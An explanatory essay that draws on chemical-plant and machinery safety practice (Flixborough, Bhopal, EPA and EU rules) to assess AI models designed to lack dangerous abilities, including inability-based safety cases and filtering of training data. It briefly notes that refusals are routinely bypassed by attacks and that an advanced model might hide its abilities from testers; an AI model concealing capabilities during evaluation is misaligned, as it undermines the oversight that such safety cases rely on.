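# Inherently safer design as a precedent for AI models built without dangerous abilities

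## What does it mean to design a hazard out?

Inherently safer design reduces or removes a hazard through basic design choices, instead of adding equipment or procedures to control it. The idea is far older than the term. *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (Santo, Rose, Keller and colleagues, 2023), an article for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives a village built on high ground as a prehistoric example. The villagers don't have to build and maintain a flood wall, as they would if they lived on the flood plain. A wall may hold for a century, but it has to be high enough for the worst flood, and if it breaks, the water reaches the houses.

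Trevor Kletz, an engineer at the British chemical company ICI, turned this into a design philosophy in a lecture he published in 1978. Safety rules for chemical plants, machinery and nuclear reactors now include some version of the preference for removing a hazard over controlling it. Some AI developers have recently begun trying something similar by training a model so that it never acquires a particular dangerous ability.

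### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a source of possible harm, from risk, which combines how likely the hazard is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be. *Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, illustrates the difference with water on the floor of a room. The water is a slipping hazard. A barrier that keeps people out of the room makes the risk very small but leaves the water where it was. Mopping the floor removes the hazard, so it no longer matters whether somebody moves the barrier.

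Whether the village on the hill has removed a hazard depends on how the hazard is defined, since the river still floods. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), from Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), discusses the same difficulty using a flammable substance in storage, where the hazard could be either the storage or the properties of the substance. HSE starts from the storage, because that description leads to measures someone can take, such as keeping less of the substance or not storing it at all. For the villagers, likewise, the useful description of the hazard is floodwater where people live, and the hill removes that. The same choice arises with AI. Information about how to make a weapon may be in a library whatever a developer does, but the developer can act on the model's ability to help someone use it.

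### Two ways of ranking safety measures

The best-known ranking is the hierarchy of controls. The version in CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, which comes from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, has five levels:

1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source, for example by changing a process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution replaces the source of the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based printing ink in place of solvent-based ink.
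3. Engineering controls leave the hazard in existence and keep it away from people, with barriers or ventilation.
4. Administrative controls are rules, training and working practices, such as job rotation or limits on who may enter an area.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, comes last.

The order mostly reflects how much each measure depends on what people do. CDC explains that the top three levels work without much human action, while the bottom two need constant effort from workers and their supervisors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes a similar rationale to an international guide for writers of safety standards: properties built into a product are likely to keep working, whereas even a well-designed guard can fail or be defeated by a user, and people may not follow instructions. Under HSE's *Steps needed to manage risk*,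 employers should first ask whether they can eliminate the hazard, and consider controlling it only if they cannot. Elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to add to an existing process, but they may be the simplest and cheapest at the design stage.

Process engineers often use a different list, with four categories. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) illustrates them with a lawn mower. The table below adds the nearest level in the hierarchy of controls for each category.

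| Type of measure | How it works | Hendershot's example | Nearest level in the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Removes the hazard, or shrinks it until the consequences are tolerable | A string trimmer, which has no rotating blade | Elimination, substitution |
| Passive | Contains or blocks the hazard without sensors or moving parts | The deck that covers the blade | Engineering controls |
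| Active | Detects an unsafe condition and responds to it | A switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle | Engineering controls |
| Procedural, or administrative | Depends on people following rules and training | Training the operator to wear steel-toed shoes | Administrative controls, protective equipment |

The correspondence is loose in places. "Engineering controls" covers both the deck and the switch, although only the switch has to work at the right moment. Protective equipment has its own level in the hierarchy but is grouped with procedure here, because shoes protect only people who remember to put them on.

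A more important mismatch is that Hendershot counts a design change as inherent even if it makes a hazard smaller without removing it. One of his examples is a plant that replaced pure ammonia with a 28 percent solution in water, which cut the distance a hazardous cloud would travel after a leak by a factor of up to ten. The plant still uses ammonia, so the change is not elimination, and it is substitution only in a loose sense.

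Engineers also disagree about where inherent measures stop and passive ones begin. Santo and colleagues open with the village that needs no dike, but later list dikes and blast walls as inherently safer measures, under the heading of "moderation". Under Hendershot's definitions, both are passive. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) draws a firmer line. In its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), still a consultation draft, an inherently safe design is one that eliminates hazards or ensures that the harm cannot happen, which ONR distinguishes from passive safety. The stricter usage seems better for judging how much credit a design deserves, because passive protection can still fail even though it needs no outside power, signal or force. If a wall breaks, the people behind it face the original hazard.

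An inherent measure is not always the right answer. Hendershot says that the order of effectiveness holds "usually (but not always)", and he insists that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. For example, early refrigeration systems used ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, and sulfur dioxide. In the 1930s manufacturers turned to chlorofluorocarbons, which eliminated those hazards, but people discovered much later that the new chemicals could harm the environment.

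Most real systems also need several kinds of measure at once. Hendershot describes a chemical plant where a pipe full of waste material burst one weekend in an empty building. Investigators traced the rupture to a previously unknown decomposition reaction that needed water, a closed line and excess heat together. The company removed sources of water wherever it could (an inherent measure), added automatic shut-offs for the steam heating (active) and changed its procedures so that operators drained heated lines after use. It found no passive improvement to make. The plant had left that pipe full after transfers for more than 20 years without a rupture, although the hazard was present throughout.

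### Credit, safety cases and inability arguments

A designer who removes a hazard will want credit for it. Engineers say a feature gets credit when a regulator or assessor accepts that it may count in the safety argument. Sometimes other requirements are relaxed in return. Suppose that a planning inspector requires every village on the flood plain to have sirens and an evacuation plan. If she excuses the village on the hill, she has given credit for the hill. She would presumably want to see a survey of the ground and a record of past floods first. ONR attaches the same kind of condition when its inspectors judge the risk from accidents. They may take account of measures that reduce the radiation dose "if a satisfactory case has been made".

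The "case" here is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the village, the claim would be that floodwater will not reach the houses. The argument would be that the ground lies above any credible flood, and the evidence would be the survey and the flood record. The same case would not cover a campsite that the villagers later opened on the riverbank, because that is a different use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Operators of licensed nuclear sites in Britain must now have a safety case.

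AI researchers have borrowed the method. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe by comparing them to reasons for believing that a robber will not steal a diamond. He may be in jail (control), he may be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness), or a credible security expert may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference). He may also be an infant who cannot yet walk, in which case the diamond is safe even with no lock on the door. This last reason corresponds to an inability argument, which is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm.

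Of the four arguments, the inability argument comes closest to inherent safety. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) sketch what such an argument might look like for a current system. The top claim is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried to. The developer breaks this claim down into capability "red lines" and offers evidence that the system does not cross them. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that a case of this form would be sufficient.

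### Absent by design, or merely not found

A language model acquires its abilities in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, so that it better predicts what comes next. Most of the model's knowledge of the world comes from this stage. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of data, such as examples of good answers or human ratings of its replies.

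Developers commonly fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal is like the barrier in front of the puddle, because the model still has the dangerous ability. People also get past it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "intrinsic argument" both for a system that cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it and for a system trained to refuse, although only the first lacks the ability to cause the harm.

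The claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability can rest on two quite different grounds. The usual one is testing, and Clymer and colleagues lay out the steps. A red team, meaning testers who play the part of an attacker, lists ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Testing directly whether the model can develop a bioweapon would be dangerous, so the team devises safe proxy tasks, such as answering basic questions about the subject, chosen so that a model that fails them could not do the real thing. The testers then fine-tune the model to perform these tasks and check whether it still fails. Even if it does, the developer has to argue that fine-tuning would have brought the ability out if it were there, that the model will not gain it after release, and that the red team was about as resourceful as real attackers.

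An inability that rests only on such failures is a found inability. It is hard to confirm, because proving that a model has an ability is much easier than proving that it lacks one. One success shows that a model can do a task, while a failure may mean only that the testers prompted it badly or gave it poorer tools than later users will have. A sufficiently advanced model might also hide what it can do. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, shows how misleading harmless results can be. When the researchers withheld screenshots from the agents in 200 test cases, the average share of unsafe outcomes fell from 13.0 to 4.1 percent. The agents had not become more careful, but the share of cases in which they did nothing useful at the decisive moment had risen from 35.3 to 77.0 percent.

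The other ground is how the developer built the model. A designed inability is one that developers aimed for when they chose the data, the architecture or the training. For example, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered material related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tested whether further training on up to 305 million tokens (fragments of text) would bring the knowledge back. Balesni, Hobbhahn, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, note that an inability argument could in theory draw on an understanding of the system, though developers typically base it on tests.

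Feakins and colleagues think that this habit puts AI out of step with other safety-critical industries. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the argument for their safety. AI developers, in their view, mostly argue that a system is safe because they could not find a problem at the end. Yet Feakins and colleagues also doubt that design alone is enough. In their worked example, a model's ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons comes from its pretraining data, which is so large that developers cannot completely design the ability out.

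When developers design a model to lack a dangerous ability, the design gives a reason to expect the model to fail at the dangerous task, which a test result alone does not. But "designed" describes only what the developers intended, and a filter can miss things. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares filtering training data to inherently safe design, but says the method's value depends on whether it reduces risk reliably and demonstrably in practice. So far there are signs that models can robustly lack knowledge in complex scientific fields, but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Regulators and others who rely on such a model therefore face a question that other industries have faced before, which is how much weight to give a developer's removal of the source of an ability, and what the developer must show first.

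## How do chemical plants remove hazards, and do regulators reward it?

The modern practice of removing hazards from chemical plants grew out of an explosion at Flixborough, England, in June 1974. The plant reacted cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, with air to make ingredients for nylon. According to *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer* (Edwards, 2014), the cyclohexane passed through six large reactors at 155°C and ten times atmospheric pressure, but only 6 percent of it reacted on each pass. So the plant had to send about 17 tons through the reactors to convert one ton, and it held a very large stock of hot liquid under pressure.

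When one reactor began to leak, the staff removed it and connected the reactors on either side of it with a temporary pipe. No chartered engineer had properly designed the connection, and the only drawing of it was in chalk on the workshop floor. The pipe's bellows failed, and about 40 tons of cyclohexane vapour escaped and exploded. The explosion killed 28 people and would have killed many more on a weekday.

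Murphy and Ackroyd (2024), in *Application of Inherent Safety Principles to Plant Design*, have no doubt that the badly engineered pipe was the main cause of the accident, which better procedures might have prevented. But they add that the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less cyclohexane, if the liquid had been below its normal boiling point, or if the control room had been further away.

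Before Kletz, companies had mostly tried to control hazards with better procedures, more automatic safety devices and better emergency response. In December 1977, he gave a lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", published the following May. He asked mainly whether plants needed such large quantities of dangerous materials, but also whether safer materials would do and whether processes had to run at such high temperatures and pressures.

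Kletz argued for less in the lecture than its title suggests. Hendershot's 2012 article in CEP, a magazine for chemical engineers, quotes a passage in which Kletz rejects any ban on large stocks. He expected that alternative processes would take time to develop and would often prove impossible, and he thought good design and operation could keep a large stock under control where a plant needed one. He complained that designers had given "no conscious thought to the size of the inventory" and had accepted whatever the process required.

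### Four strategies

Engineers now usually group inherently safer measures under four strategies: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

Minimising means keeping less of a hazardous material, or making the equipment that holds it smaller. Hendershot describes a company that reacted chemicals with chlorine in a stirred tank. The company replaced the tank with a reactor a third of the size that mixed the chemicals more intensively. The new reactor cut batch time by 75 percent and halved chlorine use.

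Substituting means using a less hazardous material or a different chemical route. For many years, manufacturers made acrylate esters using acetylene, carbon monoxide, nickel carbonyl and hydrogen chloride. Acetylene is reactive and flammable, and the other three are toxic. Most producers now start from propylene, which is still a fire hazard, but Hendershot considers the newer route clearly safer.

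Moderating means keeping the hazardous material but using it in a milder form or under milder conditions. The plant that switched to diluted ammonia used this strategy, and Edwards explains why it works. At 21°C pure ammonia has a vapour pressure of 8.8 atmospheres, so a plant has to store it in a pressure vessel, and it vaporises quickly if it escapes. In a 19 percent solution its vapour pressure is much less than one atmosphere, so a spill does not boil off into a large cloud. Chilling chlorine also lowers its vapour pressure and shrinks the cloud from a leak, but it depends on working refrigeration, while diluted ammonia needs no equipment to stay dilute. An assessor might reasonably credit the two measures differently, even though engineers class both as moderating.

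Simplifying means removing complexity that gives people and equipment more chances to fail. One company made methyl acetate, a solvent, using a reactor and nine columns. It redesigned the process so that the reaction and much of the separation took place in a single column, with two more columns to finish the separation. The change also removed a lot of piping and many flanges, which are joints that can leak.

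### Bhopal and the stored intermediate

The case for minimising became much harder to ignore in 1984, when methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. According to Edwards, the leak killed at least 3,000 people and permanently damaged the health of over 100,000. Methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, a chemical that a plant makes in one step and uses up in a later one. The operators kept a large stock of it in tanks for convenience, and it was still there even though the plant was not running at the time.

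Water got into one of the tanks, possibly through a leaky valve, and reacted with the methyl isocyanate. Heat from the reaction boiled the liquid, and vapour escaped through the tank's relief valve. A scrubber should have cleaned the vapour before it reached the air, but it was not operating. A flare should have burned the vapour, but workers had removed the corroded pipe that led to it. Working safeguards might have saved many people, but a plant without the tank would not have had this accident.

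A break in a pipe that carries an intermediate straight to the next step can release the pipe's contents, plus whatever flows in before the supply stops. A hypothetical pipe 10 metres long and 5 centimetres across would hold about 20 litres. If 10 litres a minute flowed through it and the supply stopped after two minutes, a break would release about 40 litres. A 40,000-litre tank could release everything in it, a thousand times as much.

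This comparison assumes no large stock at either end of the pipe. The pipe that broke at Flixborough connected large reactors full of hot cyclohexane, and 40 tons escaped. Fitting a pipe between two full vessels therefore achieves very little, and a company that wants the benefit has to remove the stock.

After Bhopal, some companies quickly reduced the amount of dangerous chemicals they kept on site. Edwards describes an American plant that had methyl isocyanate shipped 1,200 miles by rail tank car. Within six months of the disaster, the plant had installed a process that made the chemical on site and immediately reacted it to form the final product. It then never held more than a few pounds at a time, and by Edwards's account it had released none since. Hendershot reports a similar change at a European manufacturer that used to store many tons of phosgene, a toxic gas, between two processes.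 The manufacturer developed a unit that could start up whenever the second process needed phosgene and feed it in directly, without storage.

An insecticide plant in West Virginia still had a tank of methyl isocyanate in August 2008, when a runaway reaction burst a nearby vessel, killing two people and injuring eight. The plant had assessed the danger of an explosion next to the tank and had fitted a shield against debris and water cannons to keep the tank cool in a fire. Murphy and Ackroyd credit these measures with preventing a far worse accident and present the case as a success for inherent safety. Under the stricter usage that Britain's nuclear regulator prefers, the shield was a passive measure and the cannons were an active one, and neither was inherent safety because the methyl isocyanate was still there.

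### Why engineers say "safer" and not "safe"

Removing one hazard can create another, as the chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants showed. In the CEP article, Hendershot doubts that any technology will ever be inherently safer in every respect. Sometimes a hazard cannot be removed because it is the property people want. Gasoline is useful because it burns, so a refinery can keep less of it on site but cannot make it nonflammable.

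Murphy and Ackroyd give the example of choosing a solvent. A solvent with a low boiling point can help prevent a runaway reaction, because boiling carries away heat and limits the temperature. But it also evaporates more easily, which increases the danger of fire.

A hazard can also move to another site. Many water treatment plants disinfect with chlorine gas, and some have switched to bleach, which is much less dangerous to store. But bleach is made with chlorine, and AIChE warns that the switch may therefore increase the amount of chlorine at the bleach factory and transfer the risk there. Edwards points out that bleach may also need more truckloads than liquefied chlorine.

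Engineers usually reply that a company should compare the whole supply chain before it decides. Some commenters on proposed US rules drew a different conclusion, and raised the shifting of risk as a concern about making companies adopt safer technology. The concern is fair, but it doesn't show that the chlorine should stay where it is. A leak at a remote bleach factory may threaten fewer or more people than a leak at a waterworks in the middle of a town, so somebody has to compare the two sites.

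### Credit through quantity thresholds

Regulators reward the removal of a chemical hazard most automatically through the rules that decide which sites the law covers. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a Risk Management Program to prevent accidental chemical releases. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to amend the programme, explains that the programme covers sites that hold more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance in a process. The threshold is 1,000 pounds for hydrogen fluoride, which some refineries use to make gasoline components and which is lethal at 30 parts per million.

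Operators above the threshold must analyse the worst possible release, review their accident history, run a prevention programme, coordinate with local emergency services and file a plan with EPA. Operators below it have none of these duties. Quantities also determine which sites fall under the process safety standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, and under the European Union's Seveso directive on major industrial accidents.

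A waterworks that holds enough chlorine gas to exceed the threshold can leave the programme by replacing the gas with bleach, provided it holds no other listed substance above the relevant limit. The operator doesn't have to prove that the overall risk has fallen, and an inspector can confirm the change by checking that the cylinders have gone. If the operator brings back enough cylinders to exceed the threshold, the programme's duties apply again.

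The waterworks gets this credit even if the bleach factory now holds more chlorine than before. But the factory must also comply with the programme if its stock exceeds the threshold, so the duties usually apply to whichever site holds the chlorine.

Thresholds are a crude way to reward a safer design. A refinery that cut the hydrogen fluoride in a process from 50,000 pounds to 1,100, a reduction of almost 98 percent, would still be above the threshold. If it removed another 200 pounds, hydrogen fluoride would no longer bring that process into the programme. Even then, the refinery's flammable materials could keep it in the programme.

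EPA's rules soften this a little by sorting processes above the threshold into three levels. The lowest, Program 1, has minimal requirements. To qualify, a process must have had no release with off-site consequences in the past five years, and no school, hospital or similar place can be within reach of its worst-case release. A smaller stock generally means a smaller danger zone, so a company that reduces its stock may qualify for Program 1 while still above the threshold, though it needs a worst-case analysis and a clean accident record, not just a count of its cylinders.

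Both kinds of relief rely on a quantity that an inspector can measure. An AI model's abilities can't be weighed as a chemical can, so a regulator who wanted to copy the threshold rule would first have to find something else to measure.

### Duties to look for safer alternatives

A threshold gives companies a reason to reduce their stocks but doesn't require them to. Some regulators have gone further and required companies to look for alternatives. In 2008 New Jersey extended this requirement to every facility under its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act. According to the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary/Update* (2022), the facilities had to review inherently safer technology and submit their first reports by September 2, 2008. Contra Costa County in California also requires a review for processes that handle certain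 hazardous substances.

EPA has changed its mind several times about whether to make companies analyse safer technologies. Some commenters asked for this requirement when EPA issued its main rule in 1996. EPA refused, arguing that the teams who studied a plant's hazards already suggested such changes regularly and that a legal duty would add no benefit. The table shows what it has done since.

| EPA action | Who has to look for safer alternatives | Who has to adopt a measure |
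|---|---|---|
| 1996 rule | Nobody | Nobody |
| 2017 rule | Paper, petroleum and chemical plants with processes at the strictest level, Program 3 | Nobody |
| 2019 rule | Nobody | Nobody |
| 2024 rule | Petroleum and chemical plants with Program 3 processes | A higher-risk group of those plants |
| 2026 proposal | Companies that build new Program 3 processes, in any industry | Nobody |

The higher-risk group in the 2024 rule consists of plants within a mile of another such plant, refineries that use hydrogen fluoride, and plants with a recent reportable accident. These plants must assess whether inherently safer designs are practicable. They must also adopt at least one inherent or passive measure, or a combination of alarms, automatic systems and procedures that reduces the risk as much as a passive measure would. Even the strictest federal rule therefore allows a plant to keep its hazard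 if it adds safeguards.

Most of these duties were set to take effect on May 10, 2027. EPA announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the rule, and in February 2026 it proposed to drop the duties for existing plants. It would instead rely on inspections and on enforcement against plants with poor safety programmes. EPA argues that owners are best placed to decide when to change a process, and that a change can introduce hazards nobody recognised during the review. It also cites the expense, since replacing or modifying a hydrogen fluoride unit can cost between $50 million and $900 million.

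The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *Trump Administration Weakens Safeguards, Putting Millions of People at Risk* (2026) that the rollback endangers workers, emergency crews and people who live near the plants. The argument may well continue in court, since each of the recent rules has drawn lawsuits. Most of that litigation is pending but dormant, according to the law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026).

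### Did the duties change anything?

Nobody has shown convincingly whether duties to analyse alternatives reduce accidents. When EPA repealed its first version in 2019, it relied on a comparison showing that accident rates were no lower in places with similar duties than in the country as a whole. Three years later it decided that the comparison was too weak to rely on. The relevant industries in New Jersey had between zero and two accidents a year, too few to support a conclusion in either direction. For its 2024 rule, EPA relied on case studies, its own technical judgement and the views of researchers and the Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigates chemical accidents. In 2026 it still described the data from New Jersey and Contra Costa as limited.

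The 2019 comparison could also miss the plants where reviews worked best, because it used accident rates among facilities that the programmes regulated. A waterworks that got rid of its chlorine after a review might leave the programme and so disappear from the figures.

EPA's latest case for repeal rests mainly on costs. Accidents at the plants that would have to adopt a measure cost an average of about $278 million a year between 2014 and 2023. EPA estimates that the reviews and changes at those plants would cost about $209 million a year, so the requirements would have to prevent at least 75 percent of the accident costs to break even. EPA knows of no data suggesting that they would.

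That calculation is useful but incomplete. EPA acknowledges that the accident costs leave out some kinds of damage. Ten years of records also provide little information about very rare disasters, which Kletz's approach is best suited to prevent. A similar average for pesticide plants over the ten years before Bhopal would have given no sign of that disaster.

The 662 plants in the higher-risk group make up less than 6 percent of registered facilities but had 27 percent of the accidents with effects beyond the site. Their share is high partly because a recent accident is one of the ways into the group. EPA also stresses, correctly, that most of these accidents happened at plants outside the group, but the figures give little reason to think it had aimed the duty at the wrong plants.

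There is more agreement about when to choose a safer process. EPA accepts that the best opportunity comes early in design, before a company has paid for the equipment. Under its 2026 proposal, companies designing new Program 3 processes would have to consider inherent measures first, then passive, active and procedural ones, and document what they considered. EPA would also collect information on which safer designs they adopted, and whether cost or technical difficulty ruled out the others. EPA could tell from these records whether a review had changed a design, which it cannot tell from accident rates, but the records would cover only new processes.

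## What must a machine's design do before guards and warnings count?

EPA's 2026 proposal would make companies consider inherent measures first when they build a new process, but it would leave the choice to them. Machinery makers in the European Union, by contrast, must design out as much risk as they can before they rely on guards, and they may use warnings only for the risk that is left.

### The three steps

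The method comes from ISO 12100, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that sets out general principles for designing safe machines. A designer starts with a risk assessment. She decides what the machine is for and how people might predictably misuse it, lists the hazards, and estimates how likely each one is to injure someone and how badly. If the risk is too high, she reduces it in three steps, which Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe:

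1. Inherently safe design avoids the hazard or limits the risk, for example by leaving out sharp edges or choosing a weaker motor.
2. Technical protection covers guards, which are physical barriers, and protective devices, such as a light barrier that shuts the machine down when someone crosses the beam.
3. Information for users explains the intended use and the remaining risk, for example on a warning sign.

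The second step combines Hendershot's passive measures, such as a fence, with his active measures, such as a light barrier. The third includes most of his procedural measures.

The designer has to keep repeating the assessment, because a safety measure can create a new hazard. A fence can trap somebody between the mesh and the machine. Adler and Klaes point out that even an automatic shutdown can be dangerous at the wrong moment.

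The current edition of the standard dates from 2010. According to ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a revised edition will replace it. Certifico, an Italian trade site, gives 15 September 2026 as the date voting closed on a third version, and the revised edition was still a draft then. The German standards body DIN lists new material on hygiene, cybersecurity and protection against corruption.

### A worked example

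Suppose the machine is an arm that carries parts between two benches. It weighs 10 kg and moves at 1 metre per second. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so if the whole arm moves at that speed, it has ½ × 10 × 1² = 5 joules. If the designer halves the speed, it has ½ × 10 × 0.5² = 1.25 joules, a quarter as much. Halving the mass instead would remove only half the energy.

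The slower arm can still cut someone with a sharp corner, and a strong motor can still crush a hand against the bench. So the designer also rounds off the corners and limits the force. Then she assesses the arm again. Each trip now takes twice as long, so an impatient worker may be more tempted to reach past the arm.

If the motor and gears cannot drive the arm faster than 0.5 metres per second, the speed limit is part of the design. If she keeps a fast motor and caps its speed in software, a fault or a changed setting can bring back all 5 joules. The software cap is closer to active safety because it depends on a control signal. A language model trained to refuse dangerous requests resembles the arm with the software cap.

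The arm can still hit someone, so in the second step she puts a fence around it and a light barrier across the opening. If the barrier fails, the first step still protects whoever walks in, because the arm has 1.25 joules of energy instead of 5. In the third step she adds a label and a manual section, which don't change how hard the arm hits. They warn maintenance workers that the arm can move while they are inside the fence, and they set out the training those workers need.

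If the benches are 2 metres apart, the slow arm takes four seconds per trip instead of two. Adler and Klaes think that such losses very often make inherently safe design too limiting for autonomous machines. A protective device could slow the arm only when a person is near, which would save most of the lost time, but safety would then depend on detecting the person.

Detection is a particular problem if it relies on machine learning. Engineers grade safety functions by how reliable they have to be, and at the strictest grade a function may fail only once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned models on common classification tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand. Even the best of those models would fail ten times as often as the strictest grade allows. Many machines don't need that grade, and the figures are from 2022, but they show why a designer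 might accept a slower arm.

### The order as a legal duty

Annex I of the EU's Machinery Directive, *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), requires manufacturers to apply the three steps "in the order given". The rules have applied since 29 December 2009, according to EU Monitor's summary, *Directive 2006/42*. Lawmakers adopted a replacement, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), in June 2023 but deferred its application to give companies and national authorities time to prepare.

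Annex III of the Regulation keeps the order of the steps but makes the first one stricter. Under the Directive, manufacturers must "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible", which ranks elimination and reduction equally. The Regulation instead requires them to "eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks". A manufacturer may therefore slow a moving arm instead of removing it only if removing it is not possible.

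A warning cannot replace a feasible design change under either law, because the third step covers only the risks that remain after the first two. A designer who could halve the speed may not leave it at 1 metre per second and put up a sign instead. Similarly, manufacturers may fit emergency stop buttons as a backup to other safeguards but not as a substitute.

The duty has limits. Machines must be fit for their function, so if an arm has to keep up with a conveyor belt, its maker may leave it that fast and rely on the fence. Under both laws, a manufacturer that can't meet an objective because of the state of the art must come as close as it can. According to the Regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, economic requirements count too. In most cases the manufacturer is the first to judge what is possible.

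Most of the detailed safety requirements in both laws apply only if the corresponding hazard exists in the machine, so a designer who removes all the moving parts doesn't have to add guards against them. Some duties apply to every design, including following the order of priority and providing markings and instructions. The requirements for moving parts still apply to the slowed arm, because it still moves.

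A manufacturer usually claims this credit without asking a regulator first. It does its own assessment and keeps technical documents that the authorities can demand. For some higher-risk categories, an independent assessor must take part. Under the Regulation, those categories include safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning, partly because such systems are opaque and depend on their data. A manufacturer can therefore assess an ordinary fence on its own, but not a person detector that relies on such learning.

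The hazard must be absent both in the conditions the manufacturer foresees and in foreseeable abnormal situations. Manufacturers must also allow for misuse, but only misuse that follows from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as reaching past a slow arm. The Regulation also requires them to design control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by outsiders. But most machinery law deals with careless users, while a developer who removes a weapons-related ability from an AI model is mainly worried about people who would try to get it back.

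Machinery law can make customers responsible for changes they make to a machine. If a factory replaces the arm's motor with a faster one, the original manufacturer had not planned for this, and the change requires significant new protective measures, the factory counts as the manufacturer under the Regulation and must assess the arm again. Hobbyists who modify a machine for their own use are exempt. This is tolerable for machinery because a dangerous arm in a garage mostly threatens the people in the garage. A similar exemption would be harder to defend for someone who fine-tunes an AI model at home to restore a dangerous ability.

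### How standards help manufacturers show compliance

Phrases such as "if that is not possible" leave a lot open to dispute, and harmonised standards settle some of the disputes in advance. The European Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a standard that fills in the detail of the legal requirements, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must presume that a machine built to the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

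The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and an authority can still show that a particular machine is unsafe. Manufacturers don't have to follow the standard if they demonstrate in their technical file that another solution meets the law, but this takes more work because they have to build the whole argument themselves.

ISO 12100 is the general standard on which committees base standards for particular safeguards or types of machine. Its European version supports compliance with the Directive. But Certifico reports that the 2010 edition has no such status under the Regulation and does not cover all of the Regulation's requirements, so the Regulation may start to apply before a general standard is ready. The Commission can issue its own specifications if the standards bodies refuse its request for a standard or miss the deadline.

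Machine learning widens the gap. Adler and Klaes found that the existing standards assumed conventionally programmed software, so a manufacturer could hardly use them to show that a learned safety function complied. They propose assurance cases instead, which work like safety cases. Writing and checking an assurance case takes longer than following a standard, but it requires the manufacturer to state its assumptions, such as what clothing workers must not wear so that an infrared camera can detect them.

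### Article 9 of the AI Act

The fifth paragraph of Article 9 of the EU's AI Act contains a similar list for "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's page *Article 9* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The table compares this list with the two machinery laws.

| | Machinery Directive | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, Article 9(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | "In the order given" | "In the order given" | No explicit order |
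| Design | Eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible | Eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks | Eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible |
| Protection | Necessary measures against risks that the maker cannot eliminate | The same | Adequate mitigation and control of such risks, "where appropriate" |
| Information | Remaining risks, training and protective equipment | The same | Required information and, where appropriate, training for deployers |
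| Goal | Eliminate any risk over the machine's lifetime | The same | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" |

The AI Act still puts design first, but only by implication. Its second clause applies to risks "that cannot be eliminated", so a provider (the company responsible for the system) has to consider eliminating a risk before mitigating it. The first clause, like the older machinery wording, accepts either elimination or reduction.

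The main limit on the design duty is the phrase "technically feasible", which, read alone, depends on what engineers can do and not on cost. But another paragraph restricts the whole article to risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information, so cost may still matter. Before selling a system, providers must also test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.

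The larger problem for a designed inability is that the first clause covers "design and development" without ranking the methods within it. Training a model to refuse and removing dangerous material from its training data are both part of development. A provider could reasonably claim that either satisfies the clause, although only removing the material aims to remove the ability. The equivalent choice between a weaker motor and a software cap would face more scrutiny under machinery law.

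It is also unclear whether providers must adopt measures against foreseeable misuse. They must evaluate its risks, but the paragraph requiring measures refers back only to risks from the intended use. The fifth paragraph then covers every risk they have identified and evaluated, so the omission may just be loose drafting.

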